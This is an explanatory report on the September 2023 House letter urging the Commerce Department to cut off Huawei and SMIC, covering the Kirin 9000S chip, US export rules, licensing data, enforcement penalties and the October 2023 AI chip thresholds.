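# The September 2023 House letter urging the Commerce Department to cut off Huawei and SMIC

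## The phone, the two companies and the export rules in September 2023

On September 14, 2023, ten Republican members of the US House of Representatives, led by Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Michael McCaul, wrote to Alan Estevez, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports with both civilian and military uses. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment, had just released a phone with an advanced processor from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and the members took this as a sign that someone had broken US export rules and that BIS had been too lax. In the letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), they asked for seven measures, from revoking every license for the two companies to criminal charges against their executives. The letter was not binding, but it matters because four of its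 signers, including McCaul, chaired full committees, and because the requested measures show how much further the US could tighten its years-old restrictions on the two companies.

### The Mate 60 Pro and its processor

Huawei launched the phone, the Mate 60 Pro, on August 29, 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, described the launch as unexpected in *US lawmaker calls for ending Huawei, SMIC exports* (2023). Huawei advertised satellite calls but did not say how powerful the phone's chip was, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). Outsiders learned about the processor, the Kirin 9000S, by taking phones apart.

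TechInsights, a company that dissects electronics at a laboratory in Ottawa, published the first detailed findings within days. Its analysts measured the die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) at 107 square millimeters, 2% larger than that of Huawei's earlier Kirin 9000, and identified SMIC as the manufacturer from features on its surface. They also measured the spacing of the transistor gates, of the thin silicon fins that form the transistors, and of the lowest layers of wiring. These dimensions were smaller than those of SMIC's 14-nanometer process and larger than those TechInsights had seen in 5-nanometer chips, so the analysts concluded that it was a 7-nanometer chip. The term "7-nanometer" refers to a manufacturing generation rather than the size of any one part. Yole Group's teardown, *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s SoC in HUAWEI Mate 60 Pro*, also identified SMIC's 7-nanometer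 process.

The chip was behind the world's most advanced. Apple and Huawei had both sold phones with 7-nanometer processors, made by TSMC of Taiwan, in late 2018, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. In 2020 US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC, and its phone business collapsed. Early in 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, compared with 240 million in 2019. The new processor, designed by Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, had a 5G modem on the same die. Washington was alarmed because Huawei was selling 5G phones again, with a chip made in a Chinese factory.

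### A 7-nanometer chip without EUV

Chip factories print circuits with light. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, shine light onto it in the pattern of a mask, wash away part of the film and etch the uncovered silicon or metal, then repeat the process for each layer. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China, reportedly after an informal understanding with the Trump administration in early 2020. SMIC had to work with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the best of which use 193-nanometer light.

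A single DUV exposure can print lines that repeat about every 80 nanometers, but the densest layers of a 7-nanometer chip need lines about twice as close together. Factories get around this limit with multiple patterning. In its simplest form, engineers split one dense pattern into two sparse ones, each with its own mask. The factory prints and etches the first pattern, recoats the wafer, aligns the second mask so its lines fall in the gaps, and prints and etches again. Another version uses one fewer exposure. The factory prints widely spaced lines, grows a thin film along both sides of each, and strips the original lines away. This leaves two walls of film for each original line, or four if the process is done twice.

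None of this was new, since TSMC had reached mass production at 7 nanometers by 2018 without EUV. According to a short trade item, *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs* (2022), TSMC and Samsung both used quadruple patterning for their early 7-nanometer chips. The sequence SMIC followed is not public, and a teardown cannot determine it. Writing for TechInsights about an earlier SMIC chip, Abt explained in *SMIC's Next Generation Process* that the analysis reveals structures, materials and dimensions but cannot identify the machines that produced them.

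The method is slow and wasteful because each extra pass takes time on expensive machines, and a chip fails unless every pattern lands within a few nanometers of the last. Unnamed industry sources told CSIS that SMIC's yield, the share of usable chips on a finished wafer, was roughly 50%, a figure best read as an estimate. TSMC had reached 76% in 2017, also without EUV. Yield directly affects whether SMIC could supply the chip in volume, since a wafer costs the same to process however many of its chips work.

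SMIC had also been making 7-nanometer chips for some time. In 2022, TechInsights reported one in a Bitcoin-mining machine in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*. MinerVa, which made the machine, dated the chip's production to July 2021, according to SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* (2022). That chip measured only 19.3 square millimeters and lacked the dense blocks of memory that a phone processor needs, which made it much easier to manufacture. The Kirin 9000S was more than five times as large and contained such memory. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* records that SMIC made it with its second-generation 7-nanometer process, N+2, and that it was the first chip of its kind that TechInsights had found from a Chinese factory.

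SMIC had been working on its N+2 manufacturing process since at least early 2020, before the United States placed any company-specific restriction on it.

### Licenses, the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Items "subject to the EAR" include goods, software and technology in or from the United States, and some items from abroad. Many of these can go to China without a license. When a shipment does need one, the seller applies for it, rather than a buyer such as Huawei or SMIC.

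BIS reviews license applications together with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Thea D. Rozman Kendler, who ran the licensing arm of BIS, told a House subcommittee that officials consider the technology, the buyer, the other parties and the intended use, and deny a license where they see a substantial risk of diversion (Kendler 2023, *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). In 2022 the agencies reviewed 5,064 applications to send items to China, took an average of about 90 days on each, and denied or returned about 26%. Kendler argued that this rate understates how many exports the rules prevent, because companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal.

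If the agencies disagree, the application goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair comes from BIS and in most cases decides alone. A dissenting agency has five days to appeal to a more senior panel, which decides by majority vote, and the case can then go to the cabinet and the president. Less than 1% of the more than 41,000 applications in fiscal year 2021 even reached the Operating Committee, according to a report that the House Foreign Affairs Committee issued under McCaul, a persistent critic of BIS.

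The Entity List restricts exports to named foreign parties that officials have "reasonable cause to believe" are acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of doing so. A committee of the same four departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, adds names by majority vote and needs a unanimous vote to remove or change one. A listing imposes a license requirement rather than an outright ban. The requirement covers items subject to the EAR, including ordinary ones that would otherwise need no license, and most license exceptions (standing permissions to ship without applying) no longer apply.

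How strictly a listing restricts exports depends on its license review policy. An application has a fair chance under case-by-case review but should normally fail under a presumption of denial. The committee's staff pointed out that neither the statute nor the regulations define "presumption of denial", and officials have approved licenses despite one.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can apply to a Chinese-made chip because the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) extends them to certain foreign goods derived from US technology. The Huawei version of the rule took its full form in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), and it has two tests.

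1. The item must be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or come from a plant in which a major component, such as a chipmaking machine, is itself such a product. BIS reads this broadly: equipment of the specified types counts if it plays a part in any stage of production, testing and inspection included.
2. A listed Huawei company must be a party to the deal, or the supplier must know that the item will go into, or help to make or develop, something that such a company produces, buys or orders.

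An item that meets both tests needs a license for reexport, for export from abroad, or for "transfer (in-country)", a handover inside one foreign country. The in-country rule can apply to the Kirin 9000S, which SMIC, a Chinese company, made in China for a Chinese customer. If SMIC etched or inspected the wafers on a machine that meets the first test, delivering the chip without a US license was illegal.

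### What applied to Huawei

The Bureau of Industry and Security put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019 (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2019). The agency relied on a federal indictment, arising from business with Iran, that charged Huawei with violating US law and deceiving investigators. It added 46 more affiliates in August 2019 and another 38 in August 2020.

The first listing left a large gap. Huawei could design its own chips with US software and have TSMC make them on US equipment, because the finished chips were not subject to the EAR. In May 2020 BIS wrote the first Huawei version of the FDPR, which covered chips that Huawei designed. Huawei could still buy other companies' chips, and it stockpiled them. In August 2020 BIS closed that route by revising the rule to apply regardless of who designed the chip.

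The published review policy for Huawei is stricter than the House Foreign Affairs Committee's description of it as a presumption of denial "only for items capable of supporting 5G". BIS had presumed denial for all items subject to the EAR from the start, and confirmed this when it added the second group of affiliates (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019). The August 2020 rule made one exception, allowing case-by-case review of foreign-made items that come under the FDPR and can support only equipment below the 5G level, such as 4G. All other items stay under the presumption of denial, as BIS repeated in a later answer on its website.

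The committee's version may be closer to what happened in practice. An earlier letter to Estevez, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) published in March, complained that BIS seemed to deny "few if any licenses" for Huawei. Estevez had told the committee the week before that the policy was still "under assessment".

### What applied to SMIC

SMIC's restrictions came later than Huawei's and were looser. BIS added SMIC and ten related companies to the Entity List in December 2020, citing China's policy of fusing military and civilian industry and evidence of SMIC's dealings with "entities of concern" in the Chinese military-industrial complex. Sellers needed a license for every item subject to the EAR. But *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020) set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers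 and below, including EUV technology, and case-by-case review for everything else.

Those two words greatly weakened the rule. Nearly every machine that can make a 10-nanometer chip can also make a 14-nanometer one, and industry sources say that sometimes more than 90% of equipment can be reused between these generations. Almost nothing is therefore unique to the advanced process. Sellers truthfully said so in their applications, and BIS often approved them. According to CSIS, almost the only sales that the listing definitely stopped were of EUV machines, whose main suppliers are not American.

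No FDPR applied specifically to SMIC. Huawei's FDPR restricted what SMIC could deliver to Huawei, but not what toolmakers could deliver to SMIC for other work. US companies that built equipment in Singapore or Malaysia could in some cases ship it to SMIC without applying for a license. The same industry sources reported that BIS became stricter after August 2021, denying nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced plants. By then SMIC had been selling 14-nanometer chips for about two years and owned nearly everything it needed for the next step.

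### The October 2022 rules

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved from restricting named companies to restricting a whole industry. Its rules limited China's access to advanced chips for artificial intelligence and supercomputers, and also covered chipmaking, mainly through a control on end use. Under this control, set out in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), anyone who knows that an item subject to the EAR will help to develop or produce chips at an advanced factory in China needs a license, even if the item is ordinary. No license exceptions apply, and officials presume denial unless the factory's owner has its headquarters in the United States or certain partner countries.

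A factory making logic chips, such as processors, counts as advanced if it works at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or builds transistors that are not flat, according to JD Supra's summary of the thresholds. Kendler gave the cut-off as 14 nanometers. McCaul's group probably got the 14-nanometer limit in its request about SMIC from here, since SMIC's own listing had used 10.

The package also required a license to send certain manufacturing tools anywhere in China, and required Americans to get a license before helping an advanced factory, even with items outside the EAR. CSIS interpreted the aim as pushing Chinese chip manufacturing back to a level before 14 nanometers by cutting off parts, maintenance and advice for existing production lines. BIS also extended a separate FDPR to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, but SMIC was not one of them.

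In practice, the rules cut off lawful US supply to SMIC's two most advanced plants in Shanghai. For its other plants, much depended on what the seller knew about how the equipment would be used. A machine for making 28-nanometer chips can often make 7-nanometer ones too, and a US supplier that believed the buyer's stated plans could still hope for case-by-case review under the 2020 listing.

Foreign suppliers had even more freedom. Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment took effect only in late July 2023, and the Netherlands' in September. China imported $5.0 billion of this equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from Japan and the Netherlands. Until January 1, 2024, Dutch companies could keep delivering machines under licenses they already held.

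## What the letter argued, and how its claims hold up

Besides McCaul of Texas, the full-committee chairs who signed were Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington (Energy and Commerce), Mike Rogers of Alabama (Armed Services) and Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin (the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party). Ann Wagner of Missouri was vice chair of Foreign Affairs. Young Kim of California led that committee's Indo-Pacific subcommittee, and Brian Mast of Florida led its oversight subcommittee. Robert Latta of Ohio, Gus Bilirakis of Florida and Morgan Griffith of Virginia led subcommittees of Energy and Commerce.

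Besides the seven measures, the members asked for a briefing by September 28 from BIS and the offices at Defense, State and Energy that oversee export controls (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). Their evidence about the phone came from press reports and a White House briefing. They wrote in the opening paragraph that the reports "suggest a violation", but in the next paragraph they treated the violation as a fact.

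The members cited four earlier letters, dating back to March 2021, to show that BIS had plenty of warning. In the oldest, Senator Marco Rubio and McCaul asked Commerce Secretary Raimondo to persuade the Dutch government to block ASML's sales of DUV machines to SMIC, and to apply a Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) to SMIC. They also wanted BIS to replace "uniquely required" in SMIC's listing with "capable of producing", and to raise the threshold from 10 to 16 nanometers. Rubio and McCaul repeated much the same request in March 2022, in a letter that McCaul (2023) later reissued with other unanswered requests. The members were right on this point, because they had identified the main weakness of the SMIC listing years before the phone appeared.

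The lawmakers' central argument was that US technology is so common in chipmaking that a 7-nanometer chip from SMIC points to an export control violation. But US technology can reach a Chinese factory legally, so proving a violation requires evidence of a more specific breach. SMIC may have obtained its tools illegally, someone may have diverted tools or parts to its advanced factory, or SMIC may have needed a license to supply Huawei.

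### Did SMIC obtain its tools lawfully?

Much of the equipment probably reached SMIC legally. The phone's chip relied heavily on machines from ASML and the US toolmakers Lam Research and Applied Materials, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese chip maker SMIC 'potentially' broke US law*, and the suppliers exported them before US and Dutch curbs on such sales took effect. Rubio and McCaul's request about ASML also implies that US law was not stopping the Dutch sales in 2021.

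The letter's complaints about illegal conduct and lax licensing are in tension here. After the first reports of a 7-nanometer SMIC chip in July 2022, written questions to Estevez, which McCaul also reissued, called the licensing policy for SMIC an "utter failure". But if BIS licensed the tools, SMIC did not break US law by buying them.

Some sales were illegal. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping ion implanters, machines that embed charged atoms in silicon, to a listed Chinese company without a license in 2021 and 2022. Applied Materials sent the machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the machines' value of about $126 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). BIS did not name the buyer in its announcement,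 but the law firm Fenwick identified it as SMIC in *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC*.

BIS also penalized smaller suppliers. In January 2026, it imposed a $1.5 million penalty on the German company Exyte for transferring goods within China to SMIC's Beijing subsidiary in 2021 and 2022, according to the Volkov Law Group's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte*. It also imposed a $1.7 million penalty on the equipment maker Coastal over sales to SMIC Beijing and SMIC North, but suspended the penalty for a year because Coastal had little ability to pay, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles with Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026).

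These cases do not show that SMIC made the Kirin 9000S with illegally supplied equipment. Exyte and Coastal supplied other SMIC sites, not SMIC South, the subsidiary that runs the company's most advanced production line. The cases do partly support the members' complaint about enforcement, since the penalties came about four or five years after the shipments.

### Did tools or parts reach the advanced factory from other plants?

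In another letter to Estevez, on November 4, 2024, McCaul (2024) raised the possibility that a machine could enter China lawfully and still end up serving a factory that should not have it. He objected that BIS applied a presumption of denial only to SMIC South, so it could refuse an item to that factory and then approve the same item for a less restricted SMIC plant next to it in the production chain. Citing SemiAnalysis, he said that a "wafer bridge" connected the two so that wafers could move easily between them. With such a bridge, SMIC might not need to move the machine, because it could carry half-finished wafers to it. McCaul added that Chinese law lets the government compel a company to transfer goods even when US law forbids the transfer.

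He called SMIC South's progress a "smoking gun". He argued that the factory would lack the US tools and parts it needed if everyone had obeyed the terms of the licenses. Instead it kept improving, and was reportedly making AI processors for Huawei as well as phone chips.

That evidence is weaker than McCaul made it sound, because a bridge makes diversion easy but does not prove that it happened. McCaul also suggested that BIS had probably approved enough licenses for SMIC to stockpile what it needed, which could explain some of the progress without any diversion.

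Inspections would provide better evidence. McCaul asked BIS to start end-use checks at every SMIC site in China. These are visits to confirm that buyers are using licensed goods as promised. If China refused a full audit, he wanted BIS to pause all existing SMIC licenses. But BIS had little capacity for such work. Rubio and McCaul wrote in March 2022 that it had nine export control officers abroad, two of them in China. Another complaint, in the July 2022 questions to Estevez, was that the Chinese commerce ministry approved and scheduled visits in advance. Given these limits, the lack of a public finding of diversion is weak evidence that none occurred.

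### Did SMIC need a license to supply Huawei?

The members' argument under the Huawei foreign direct product rule (FDPR) was their strongest because it does not depend on how SMIC got its machines. Under the rule, a chip made in China with lawfully purchased US equipment can still need a US license. Gallagher argued in September 2023 that the chip probably could not exist without US technology, so SMIC "may have violated" the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's SMIC Allegedly Violated U.S. Sanctions Selling Chips to Huawei*.

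A violation would require four things:

- **A link to US technology.** SMIC has not published the list of machines it used, but the reported use of Lam and Applied Materials tools makes this link very likely.
- **A link to Huawei.** The teardowns settled this point by finding the chip in a Huawei phone.
- **Knowledge.** BIS's 2020 guide to the rule, *General Prohibition No. 3*, begins by asking whether the supplier has "knowledge" of where the product is going. SMIC was making a processor to a Huawei subsidiary's design, so it is hard to see how it could not have known.
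- **No license.** BIS keeps license applications confidential, so outsiders cannot rule out that it approved the sale. Approval would have been surprising, though, since BIS presumed denial for Huawei's 5G items.

It is harder to determine what SMIC's suppliers knew about its work for Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) gives the example of a US company that knows a foreign customer will use its test equipment to make products for Huawei. The company needs a license even if Huawei never receives the equipment. That requirement might not apply to a toolmaker that did not know about SMIC's work for Huawei.

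The public facts therefore made a violation likely but did not prove one. The members had enough evidence to say that the reports "suggest" a breach, but not enough to state it as fact.

Estevez was similarly cautious before McCaul's committee on March 21, 2024. When McCaul asked whether SMIC had violated export rules, Estevez replied, "Potentially, yes." He said BIS shared the members' concerns but refused to say whether it was investigating. McCaul answered that he was no scientist but thought SMIC had broken the law.

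Estevez also said that SMIC had obtained tools before BIS updated its controls in October 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC 'Potentially' Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says*. That timing doesn't rule out a violation by SMIC or its suppliers, because sellers had needed licenses to supply SMIC since December 2020, and a lawfully purchased machine can still make a chip that needs a license. Estevez expected the tools to "ossify over time" and SMIC's low-yield process to deteriorate, whereas McCaul's November letter described a factory that was still improving.

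No public finding or penalty against SMIC itself appears to have followed by December 2026.

### Did BIS license "hundreds of billions of dollars" in sales?

The members also complained that BIS had granted licenses "worth hundreds of billions of dollars" to companies controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, "such as SMIC", but they cited no source for the figure. When they wrote, the committee had already published two sets of license data, and BIS released a longer series in July 2024.

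| Period | Companies covered | Value approved | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 9, 2020 to April 20, 2021 | Huawei | $61.4 billion | 113 approved, 48 returned, 2 denied |
| November 9, 2020 to April 20, 2021 | SMIC | $41.9 billion | 188 approved, 17 returned, 1 denied |
| January to March 2022 | All listed Chinese companies | Over $23 billion | 8% denied |
| 2018 to 2023 | All listed Chinese parties | About $335 billion | 2,641 approved; 1,293 denied, revoked or returned |

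Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* gives the exact figures for both companies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee rounds them to $60 billion and $40 billion in its review of BIS. Adding the $23 billion from early 2022 brings the total to about $123 billion, or closer to $126 billion without the rounding. The committee's published data therefore supported the claim of "more than a hundred billion", although they covered less than nine months in total.

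The later data support the larger claim, at least on paper. BIS approved $222 billion for listed Chinese parties in 2021 alone. This total and the $335 billion overlap with the committee's figures, so they cannot be added together. They also cover every listed Chinese party, and BIS's public summary gives no total for SMIC. The public figures therefore support the claim for the whole group but not for SMIC alone. The July 2022 questions to Estevez had already confused a combined total with SMIC's own. One passage attributed $100 billion in licenses to SMIC, while another correctly gave that as the total for SMIC and Huawei together.

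The bigger problem is that a license's value is not the value of goods shipped. When the committee released its 2022 data, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied in *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) that a license usually lasts four years, that the exporter estimates how much it hopes to sell, and that many licenses go partly unused. Commerce had said in 2021 that exporters used only about half of all licenses, according to *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* (Freifeld and Alper, 2021).

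Some of the licensed goods never go to the listed company, because BIS requires a license even when that company is only an intermediary. After August 2020, the Huawei FDPR also brought foreign-made consumer goods into the licensing system, and BIS said that the value of applications then "increased exponentially". Part of the 2021 total therefore reflects stricter rules, which required licenses for trade that had previously needed none.

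BIS also argued that most of the goods were harmless. Of the Huawei licenses in the first release, 80 of 113 covered non-sensitive items that needed a license only because Huawei was listed. For SMIC, the figure was 121 of 188. BIS said the items it had approved for Huawei-related sales included exercise equipment, office furniture and touchscreen sensors.

The committee's review disputed this description. Many of the items were "EAR99", the label for goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the government's main list of controlled items. The reviewers pointed out that EAR99 goods can be highly advanced, and that Lam Research, which makes some of the world's most sophisticated chipmaking machines, told investors in 2020 that it needed no licenses to sell anything in China. Foley Hoag adds that semiconductors made up nearly half of the EAR99 and other lightly controlled items in the Huawei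 and SMIC data. For SMIC, the committee's argument is the stronger one, since the company needed ordinary chipmaking equipment.

The refusal figures also depend on whether one counts only outright denials. McCaul often said that BIS denied fewer than 1% of applications, which is correct for outright denials in the Huawei and SMIC data. But BIS also returns applications without a decision, sometimes because they are incomplete. It returned 48 Huawei applications worth almost $30 billion. If returns and revocations are counted with denials, about a third of the applications for listed Chinese parties from 2018 to 2023 failed. The failed applications were worth $545 billion, more than the approved ones. These figures do not prove that BIS was strict, because the values are again estimates and a company can refile a returned application.

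### How Congress obtained the figures

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 protects license information from disclosure but requires BIS to give it to the relevant congressional committees when a chair or senior minority member asks. McCaul, then the senior Republican on Foreign Affairs, asked in November 2020 for regular data on a wide range of licenses. BIS sent a first batch in May 2021 that covered only Huawei and SMIC. The committee, then under Democratic control, voted that October to publish the data. BIS objected that "an arbitrary snapshot in time" could politicize licensing, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. The second release, in February 2023, also had support from both parties. In a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement, McCaul thanked Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, for backing it.

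McCaul became chairman in January 2023 and soon sent Raimondo a list of six requests that BIS had ignored or only partly answered. He threatened to compel a response and announced a 90-day review of whether Commerce should keep running export controls.

The review's report concluded that the structure and policies of BIS "no longer work", and that the agency struggled to protect national security inside a department that promotes exports. Among other changes, it recommended majority votes on disputed licenses and a policy of denial for all exports to China of items that the US controls for national security reasons.

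The report's numbers only weakly support the idea that BIS was overruling more cautious departments. In fiscal year 2019, the committee that handles disputed licenses made 179 decisions without consensus, up from 112 two years earlier, but only 23 went against the majority of departments. Those figures predate SMIC's listing and most of the Huawei licensing, but they are consistent with BIS's reply that Defense, State and Energy had taken part in reviewing the licenses McCaul criticized.

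In November 2026, Mast, by then chairman, used the same law to reveal that companies had sought to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). However, the records listed the approved chips as "not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

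## How Commerce responded, and what the October 2023 rules changed

Commerce first commented on the phone about a week before the House members sent their letter. A spokesperson said the department was trying to learn more about "the purported 7nm chip", and that US restrictions had "knocked Huawei down" and forced it to reinvent itself at great cost to the Chinese government, according to WTTL's *All Eyes on Phones*. But Huawei rose to second place in China's smartphone market in the first week of September, a Counterpoint Research analyst told CNN (Toh, 2023, *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones*).

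Raimondo faced questions about the phone on September 19, five days after the letter, at a House hearing on chip subsidies. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, told her that China had "bushwhacked" her by launching it during her visit. She said she had been "upset", and the only good news was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale". She would not discuss particular investigations, but promised that Commerce investigates whenever it finds credible evidence that a company has evaded export controls. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology published the hearing transcript as *Chips on the Table* (2024).

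Besides the processor, TechInsights had found two chips from the South Korean company SK Hynix in the phone. SK Hynix said it no longer did business with Huawei and was investigating how the chips got there, Toh reported.

Raimondo's language grew stronger over the next three months. On October 4 she called the reports about the chip "incredibly disturbing" and wanted more and better tools against Huawei, according to Asia Times. On December 2 she complained that BIS had the same budget as a decade earlier. McCaul's committee published its review on December 7, stating that BIS "has not acted" on the chip. Four days later, Raimondo promised the "strongest action possible" (Xie 2023, *US Commerce Secretary Vows 'Strongest Action' on Huawei Chip Issue*). No public penalty for the phone chip followed, and three months later Estevez said only that SMIC had "potentially" broken the rules.

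None of these statements mentions a written reply to the September 14 letter or the briefing the members wanted by September 28. Neither appears to be public, although officials may have briefed the committee privately.

### Could SMIC make the chip "at scale"?

Raimondo did not define "at scale", and the answer depends heavily on whether the chips are for phones or for AI.

Making phone processors takes little factory capacity. A standard 300-millimeter wafer holds roughly 600 chips the size of the Kirin 9000S. CSIS estimated SMIC's 2023 yield at 50%, which would give about 300 working processors per wafer. At that yield, Huawei's early target of 30 million phones for 2023 would take around 8,300 wafers a month, even if every phone used the new chip.

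By 2026 SMIC was probably well past that level, though estimates vary widely:

- **Nikkei**, in February 2026, put China's entire output of relatively advanced chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).
- **UBS** estimated that China could process 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month at the 28- and 22-nanometer generations and below. SMIC's 7-nanometer lines must account for considerably less than that, as Tom's Hardware points out.
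- **SemiAnalysis** forecast 45,000 wafers a month for SMIC alone at 7 nanometers and below by the end of 2025, and 60,000 in 2026. It called this conservative in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.
- **CSIS** heard from industry sources that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

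The last two figures are a forecast and a target, so the Nikkei number better indicates what SMIC had achieved by early 2026. Even 20,000 wafers a month at a 50% yield would be enough for about 70 million phone processors a year.

AI chips use up wafers much faster than phone chips because they are far larger, so fewer fit on a wafer and a single defect ruins more silicon. CSIS estimated that only about 20% of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI processors come out fully working. At that yield, 50,000 wafers a month would make about 400,000 of them, and 20,000 wafers about 160,000, if no wafers were used for phone chips.

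Sales of Ascend chips also overstate what SMIC can do, because Huawei built some of them with stockpiled TSMC-made silicon that SemiAnalysis expected to run out within nine months. SMIC may no longer be the main obstacle to Huawei's chip production. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

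Raimondo's statement may have accurately described what Commerce knew in September 2023, but SMIC went on to make 7-nanometer chips in quantities that matter for phones. Its AI chip output is still small by Nvidia's standards but significant inside China, where Huawei had about 23% of the AI chip market in 2024 and Nvidia had 66%, according to Bernstein Research figures in KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*.

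### The October 6 letter to the White House

McCaul and Gallagher did not wait for BIS. On October 6 they wrote to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and asked the White House to step in. The letter, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Gallagher Urge White House to Rectify Commerce’s Export Control Failures*, made four requests:

1. Update the October 2022 rules and issue them in final form, closing off workarounds for advanced chips and tools.
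2. Impose full blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei, which would cut them off from US technology and the US financial system.
3. Require a license to provide cloud computing to companies in China, which could otherwise rent chips they were not allowed to buy.
4. Enforce a 60-day deadline for the Unverified List, which names foreign parties that BIS has been unable to check. Parties that miss the deadline are supposed to move to the Entity List.

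The two chairmen complained that BIS had removed 27 entities from the Unverified List in August, after those entities had spent an average of 728 days on it. The chairmen also asked whether any department had opposed the October 2022 rules or objected to the licensing policy for SMIC.

The letter overstated some points. It treated "repeated violations of U.S. law" by SMIC and Huawei as settled, although it was still only likely that SMIC had broken the law with the phone chip. It also said that SMIC was now ahead of every foundry based in the United States. That is true only if "foundry" excludes Intel, which mostly made chips for itself. The committee's own December report listed Intel among the companies already capable of 7-nanometer production.

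McCaul and Gallagher also wanted a classified briefing on the intelligence that they said had "changed [Raimondo's] opinion" between September and October. It isn't clear that her opinion had changed. She had already told the House in September that she was upset, and she could find the chip disturbing and still have no evidence that its maker could produce it in volume.

### A new test for AI chips

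Eleven days later, on October 17, BIS released two rules and a set of Entity List additions. The rules took effect on November 17.

The first rule covered AI chips and mainly targeted a workaround by Nvidia. Under the October 2022 rules, a chip needed a license for export to China if it met two thresholds. Its processing score (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed) had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processing power but a data exchange rate below the threshold.

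In the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the old processing score with "total processing performance", or TPP, and defined more precisely how to calculate it. It also dropped link speed as a test and brought in "performance density", as Mondaq explains. The formulas are short:

- TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)
- Performance density = TPP ÷ (area of the die in square millimeters)

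The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A data-center chip falls into the most restricted group if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

The A800 can do 156 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Its die measures 826 square millimeters, which gives a performance density of 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04.

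| Test | Threshold | A800 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: processing score | 4,800 | 4,992 | Yes |
| 2022: link speed, in gigabytes per second | 600 | 400 | No |
| 2023: TPP alone | 4,800 | 4,992 | Yes |
| 2023: TPP with density | 1,600 and 5.92 | 4,992 and 6.04 | Yes |

The 2022 rules did not restrict the A800 because a chip had to meet both tests, and the A800 failed the second. Under the 2023 rules, a chip had to meet only one of two sets of criteria to be restricted, and the A800 met both.

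The TPP limit alone would have covered the A800, so the density test made no difference to it. BIS added the test to prevent designers from selling several smaller chips, each below 4,800 TPP, for buyers to combine. Kendler told the House that the density threshold was meant to "preempt future workarounds", and that exporters of certain chips at or near the limits would have to notify the government before shipping.

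Nvidia still managed to stay just under the new limits with its H20 chip, which has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The lower group of restricted chips starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density, or at 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 needed no license until 2025, when the government first required one and then approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

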